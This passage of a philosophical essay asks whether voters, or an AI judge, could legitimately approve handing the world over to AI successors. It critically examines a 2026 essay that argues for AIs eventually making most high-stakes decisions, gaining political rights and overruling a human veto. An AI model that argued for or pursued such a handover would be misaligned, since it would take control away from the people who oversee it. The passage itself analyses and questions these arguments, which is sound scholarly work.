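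Raz applies the same account to democracy, whose legitimacy he says relies on "its ability to deliver sound decisions". Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, quotes this remark and objects that it leaves out the value of giving everyone an equal say. He also likens Raz's view to that of Plato, who wanted experts to rule. If only sound decisions matter, democracy has no advantage over any other method that produces them equally often.

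Even on Raz's account, judging the successors' worth accurately may not give a majority authority. The reasons that count are those of the person who has to obey, and the successors' worth is at most one of them. A father may agree that the successors would live better than his children and still have more reason to protect his children. A majority could therefore judge worth perfectly and still be a poor guide to what he should do.

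The independence condition raises a further difficulty because replacement involves several decisions at once. Whether to go on living, whether to have children and what to pass on to them are among the clearest examples of decisions people should make for themselves. As Kirby explains, Raz values autonomy because it lets people partly create their own lives through their choices. But nobody can decide alone who will govern the planet. A majority might therefore have authority over public institutions, including the rules on which machines companies may build, but not over whether any particular person makes way for those machines.

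A successionist could fairly reply that Raz treats autonomy as one value among others, which weightier reasons can defeat, so the independence condition is not absolute. But the successionist would then have to show that a person's reasons for making way for AI successors outweigh both their other reasons and the value of deciding for themselves. A vote on the successors' worth does not address either comparison.

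Raz also wrote in 2006 that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Kirby finds passages elsewhere in Raz's work that suggest otherwise, but argues that Raz needs this requirement to make obeying an authority compatible with relying on one's own judgment. Under this requirement, a reliable majority has no authority if nobody can tell that it is reliable. The vote count cannot establish the majority's reliability, because competent and incompetent voters could produce the same count.

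### When the better judge is an AI

If authority rests on accuracy alone, a more accurate judge should outrank the voters. Suppose that shared evidence limits a large electorate to being right 80 per cent of the time, and that an AI system is right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the AI will be right in about 69 per cent of the cases where they disagree, so by this standard its judgement should prevail over the majority's.

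Peter (2016), in *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*, describes a dilemma for people who defend democracy by its results. She imagines a town that will build a bridge if the design is stable. The town engineer can tell whether it is, so a vote on its stability would be pointless. When an expert knows the correct answer, either the expert should decide, which is not democratic, or the people should decide for some reason other than accuracy.

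An epistemic democrat could answer that the majority of ten million independent voters, each right 51 per cent of the time, would be more reliable than almost any expert. Peter allows that an appeal to Condorcet's theorem may escape the dilemma if nobody knows the correct answer beforehand. But this answer works only if the theorem's conditions hold. If common causes limit the majority's reliability to 80 per cent, any more reliable judge, human or not, is a rival.

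The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) welcomes this conclusion. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for Forethought, argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. The author finds it plausible that political participation is valuable only for its results, arguing that few people object to denying children the vote and that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must help decide which treatments scientists develop.

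The essay rightly takes accuracy seriously as a standard, whereas many epistemic democrats apply it only when it favours voters. But its analogies are weaker than they look. Children get the vote when they grow up, but people handing over power permanently would never get it back. Doctors can check whether a cancer treatment keeps patients alive, and even a proven treatment requires the patient's consent.

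The essay also compares a human veto over a wise AI's decisions to a beginner's veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. But a less accurate judge's veto can be useful when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose again that the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and the voters 80 per cent, with independent errors, and that each judge only says yes or no. Alone, the AI would approve 10 per cent of unworthy successors. Requiring the voters' approval as well would cut that to 2 per cent, but would raise the share of worthy successors turned away from 10 to 28 per cent. If worthy and unworthy successors are equally likely to come up, the veto is an improvement whenever a wrong approval is more than 2.25 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

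It is also hard to recognise the better judge. In *Making truth safe for democracy*, Estlund points out that we can identify a good car mechanic because everyone agrees that a car should run smoothly. In politics people disagree about the goals, so there is no agreed record of success by which to identify the wise. Judgments about the worth of a civilisation also lack the kind of agreed result that a chess game has. Rost notes that Raz would let people accept an authority whose reasoning they cannot follow, provided they can assess its track record. But an AI could have a long record on questions with checkable answers, and people could still be unsure how well it judges worth.

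Bentham's Bulldog suggests testing AIs' philosophical ability with benchmarks, and asking philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. Such tests could show that an AI finds flaws in arguments and considers objections people had missed, which is good evidence of skill. But Bentham's Bulldog also wants AIs that sometimes reach moral views no human holds, and people who cannot see why such a view is true will have trouble telling whether it is an insight or a mistake.

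The essay proposes that governments act only when AIs from several companies agree, to guard against a company building its own interests into the judge. That would help if the systems erred independently, but the three models Spiro compared made strongly correlated errors in their forecasts. Any AI would also be judging a question in which systems like it have a stake.

If accuracy alone conferred authority and an AI were the best judge, the epistemic democrat would have to accept that the AI was entitled to decide, without a vote, whether AI successors should take over. Estlund's second requirement rules this out because reasonable people can dispute an AI's wisdom. It also stops a majority from claiming authority merely because it is probably right.

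Peter thinks the epistemic case for democracy is strongest when nobody has a special claim to know the answer and people who regard each other as about equally likely to be mistaken still disagree after discussion. They should then give some weight to each other's judgments, and democratic decision-making may be appropriate. The worth of AI successors currently looks like such a question, which is a good reason not to let developers or their machines settle it for everyone else. But on Peter's account, people would vote because no one is known to be right, not because the majority probably is.

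### Whether the outvoted should change their minds

Rousseau thought that citizens who lose a vote should conclude that they were mistaken. Estlund holds that a person may have a duty to obey a decision and still use whatever evidence they trust to judge whether it was correct. Even if a majority has no authority over the dissenters, its verdict might give them a reason to change their minds.

Pettit (2006), in *When to Defer to Majority Testimony*, compares deferring to a majority on two kinds of belief. If you remember a car going through a red light, but most of the other witnesses, who were as well placed and impartial as you, independently say the light was green, you should probably accept that you were mistaken. But if you believe that abortion is gravely wrong and discover that most people whom you consider equally intelligent, informed and impartial disagree, Pettit thinks it would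 be servile to change your mind on that evidence alone, even if there is a fact of the matter and Condorcet's theorem applies.

He argues that the difference is how much each belief is tied to others. You can change your mind about the traffic light and leave nearly everything else as it was, but a belief about abortion is connected to beliefs about persons, death and duty. Beliefs about AI successors are like beliefs about abortion in this respect. Someone who comes to accept that a machine civilisation could be worth more than a human one may have to reconsider what consciousness is, whether animals matter as much as people, and what they hope for their grandchildren.

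Pettit considers three ways of deferring to a majority. Suppose Dina thinks that the successors would not be conscious, that their lives would go badly if they were, and that they are therefore not worth having. She consults Ana, Ben and Chloe. By majority, they accepted that the successors would be conscious and that their lives would go well, but denied that the successors were worth having.

- If Dina changes only the belief that someone has challenged, it may no longer fit with the rest of what she believes.
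- If she adopts the majority's view on every question, she inherits its inconsistency.
- If she changes one belief and then adjusts the others to fit, the result depends on where she starts. Beginning with consciousness, she ends up believing that the successors would be conscious and miserable. Beginning with the quality of their lives, she ends up believing that they would be unconscious but would have had good lives if they were conscious.

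Pettit suggests that deferring only to large majorities is safer. If 70 per cent think that the successors would be conscious and 70 per cent think that their lives would go well, at least 40 per cent must think both. No more than 60 per cent can then consistently deny that the successors are worth having, which is too few for Dina to have to adopt that denial as well. With a threshold of 60 per cent, up to 80 per cent might deny it, so Dina could again have to accept both premises and deny the conclusion.

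List (2006), in *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, identifies when this method guarantees consistency. Suppose that k claims cannot all be true. If more than (k − 1)/k of the people accepted each claim, fewer than 1/k would reject each one, so at least one person would have to accept them all, which no consistent person could do. For Dina's three claims, the threshold is two thirds. If being worth having required the successors to be conscious, happy, free and long-lasting, there would be five claims, counting the verdict, and the threshold would rise to 80 per cent. List adds that lower thresholds can still rule out the more blatant inconsistencies, which involve only a few claims.

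A higher threshold protects a person from contradictory beliefs but not from false ones, because a common cause can give 90 per cent of voters the same mistaken beliefs, even when those beliefs are consistent with each other.

The difficulty Pettit raises also depends on making people answer yes or no, as he acknowledges when he sets degrees of belief aside. Suppose the other three are each certain of their answers. If Dina averages their probabilities, she gets two thirds for consciousness, two thirds for good lives and one third for both, which are consistent. She could also move only part of the way towards those figures, which would respect the others' judgment without discarding her own. Pettit gives a strong reason not to reverse a conviction after losing a vote, but a much weaker reason not to become less certain of it.

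Goodin (2020) defends this sort of partial deference in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*. People follow a doctor's orders partly because the doctor gave them and partly because they judge that doctors usually know best. In his view, deference is not blind if you use your own judgment to decide whom to trust and how far. His example is a deliberative poll held before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Many participants who had opposed letting Parliament choose the president came to prefer it to a direct election. Viewers who had started with the same opinion could reasonably infer that they might have changed their minds too. A voter on AI successors could learn more from a result like that than from a vote count alone, because it shows how people who began with similar views responded to the arguments.

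Goodin also considers a practical reason to accept majority decisions. Under certain conditions, majority rule lets each person get their way more often over a long series of votes than any other rule would, so it can make sense to accept some losses. That reasoning fits taxes and roads much better than replacement, which might leave the losers with no later vote to win. Goodin adds that none of his arguments justify demanding deference from people who do not find them convincing. Partial deference can therefore explain why a dissenter might choose to go along with the majority, but it does not establish an obligation to do so.

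### How sure the majority would have to be

Even if an electorate has the authority to decide, it still has to weigh the harm of being wrong about worth, as it would about rights. Suppose approving unworthy successors would be L times as bad as refusing worthy ones. Approval then has the better expected result only if the odds that the successors are worthy exceed L to 1.

If L is a million, the required confidence is about 99.9999 per cent. This sounds out of reach, but independent voters would reach it easily. When each of them is right 51 per cent of the time, every vote of the lead multiplies the odds by 51/49. Starting from even odds, the lead must be at least

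ln(1,000,000) / ln(51/49) ≈ 345.3

or 346 votes. In an electorate of ten million, that would be a result of 5,000,173 to 4,999,827. Someone who had given the successors only a one in a million chance of being worthy would need a lead of 691.

A result that close should make people doubt the model. If ten million independent voters were each right 51 per cent of the time, they would nearly always produce a lead of about 200,000. A lead of 346 is what one would expect if they were guessing at random.

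By contrast, the verdict of the earlier electorate, whose voters shared evidence, can raise even odds to at most 4 to 1. The table compares the two cases.

| How much worse a wrong approval is (L) | Confidence required | Lead needed from independent voters at 51% | Could a vote on shared evidence be enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 75% | 28 | Yes |
| 10 times | 91% | 58 | No |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% | 173 | No |
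| 1,000,000 times | 99.9999% | 346 | No |

A small doubt about independence has nearly the same effect. Suppose someone sees a landslide for the successors and is 99 per cent sure that it came from competent, independent voters. They think there is a 1 per cent chance that it came from shared evidence that misleads 20 per cent of the time. The chance that the majority is wrong is then at least 1 per cent of 20 per cent, or 0.2 per cent, so the odds that it is right cannot exceed 499 to 1. To reach a million to one, they would have to be almost certain that the theorem's conditions held, and no number of votes could give them that certainty.

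If such electorates erred independently, ten approvals in separate referendums would put the odds that they were right at slightly more than a million to one. But a 10 per cent risk of a worldwide error, as in the earlier example, would keep those odds below 9 to 1.

### What a refusal might cost

A successionist can object that L is far below a million. Bentham's Bulldog cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, but warns readers not to take the number literally. He also guesses that a future without a handover would have less than 1 per cent of the value of the best future. If that is right, refusing worthy successors would be one of the worst mistakes anyone could make. If L were below 1, approval could be the better choice even when the successors were more likely than not to be unworthy.

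This objection is right that someone who counts only the risks of approval has assumed that the present course is safe, but it is incomplete. The same large numbers also make approving the wrong successors worse. Bentham's Bulldog fears a future run by amoral, profit-maximising AIs. Such AIs could occupy the galaxies that better ones would have filled, so a wrong approval might prevent the future the successionist hoped for.

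To be as generous as possible to the successionist, suppose the human future has no value and a worthy successor civilisation has a value of 1. If people wrongly approve worthless successors, they lose the chance of finding worthy ones later, say one half. If they wrongly refuse worthy successors, they can usually reconsider, and a century's delay would lose only a ten-millionth of a future that lasts a billion years. The larger danger is that the refusal becomes permanent. If the chance of that is 1 per cent, a wrong refusal loses about 0.01 and a wrong approval loses 0.5, so L is about 50 and odds of 4 to 1 are far too low to justify approval. If the chance is 20 per cent, L falls to 2.5 and those odds are high enough.

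So the answer depends heavily on how likely a refusal is to last. Bentham's Bulldog worries about this too, noting that early steps to prevent a handover make it less likely that one ever happens. An electorate could reduce the danger by refusing for a fixed period, say thirty years, and requiring a new vote at the end.

A majority could also approve something smaller than replacement. Bentham's Bulldog proposes letting AIs prove themselves on lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company, before taking on larger ones. If a handover came early, humans should have a legal process for taking power back. The essay also suggests a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and AIs direct the use of more distant resources. Steps like these reduce the harm a wrong approval could do. If a trial could do only three times as much harm as wrongly refusing it, even the electorate with shared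 evidence could have enough confidence to go ahead.

But a series of reversible steps can add up to an irreversible change. If voters approve five steps and are 80 per cent sure that each is right, with independent risks of error, the chance that all five are right is about 33 per cent. Each step must therefore produce new evidence before the next. A trial that created conscious minds would also be hard to undo, because those minds might have a right not to be deleted.

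One of the essay's favoured routes to a handover is to give digital minds political rights. The essay predicts that these minds could become so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions. Humans could repeal those rights while they were still a majority of voters, but after that they would need the AIs' votes.
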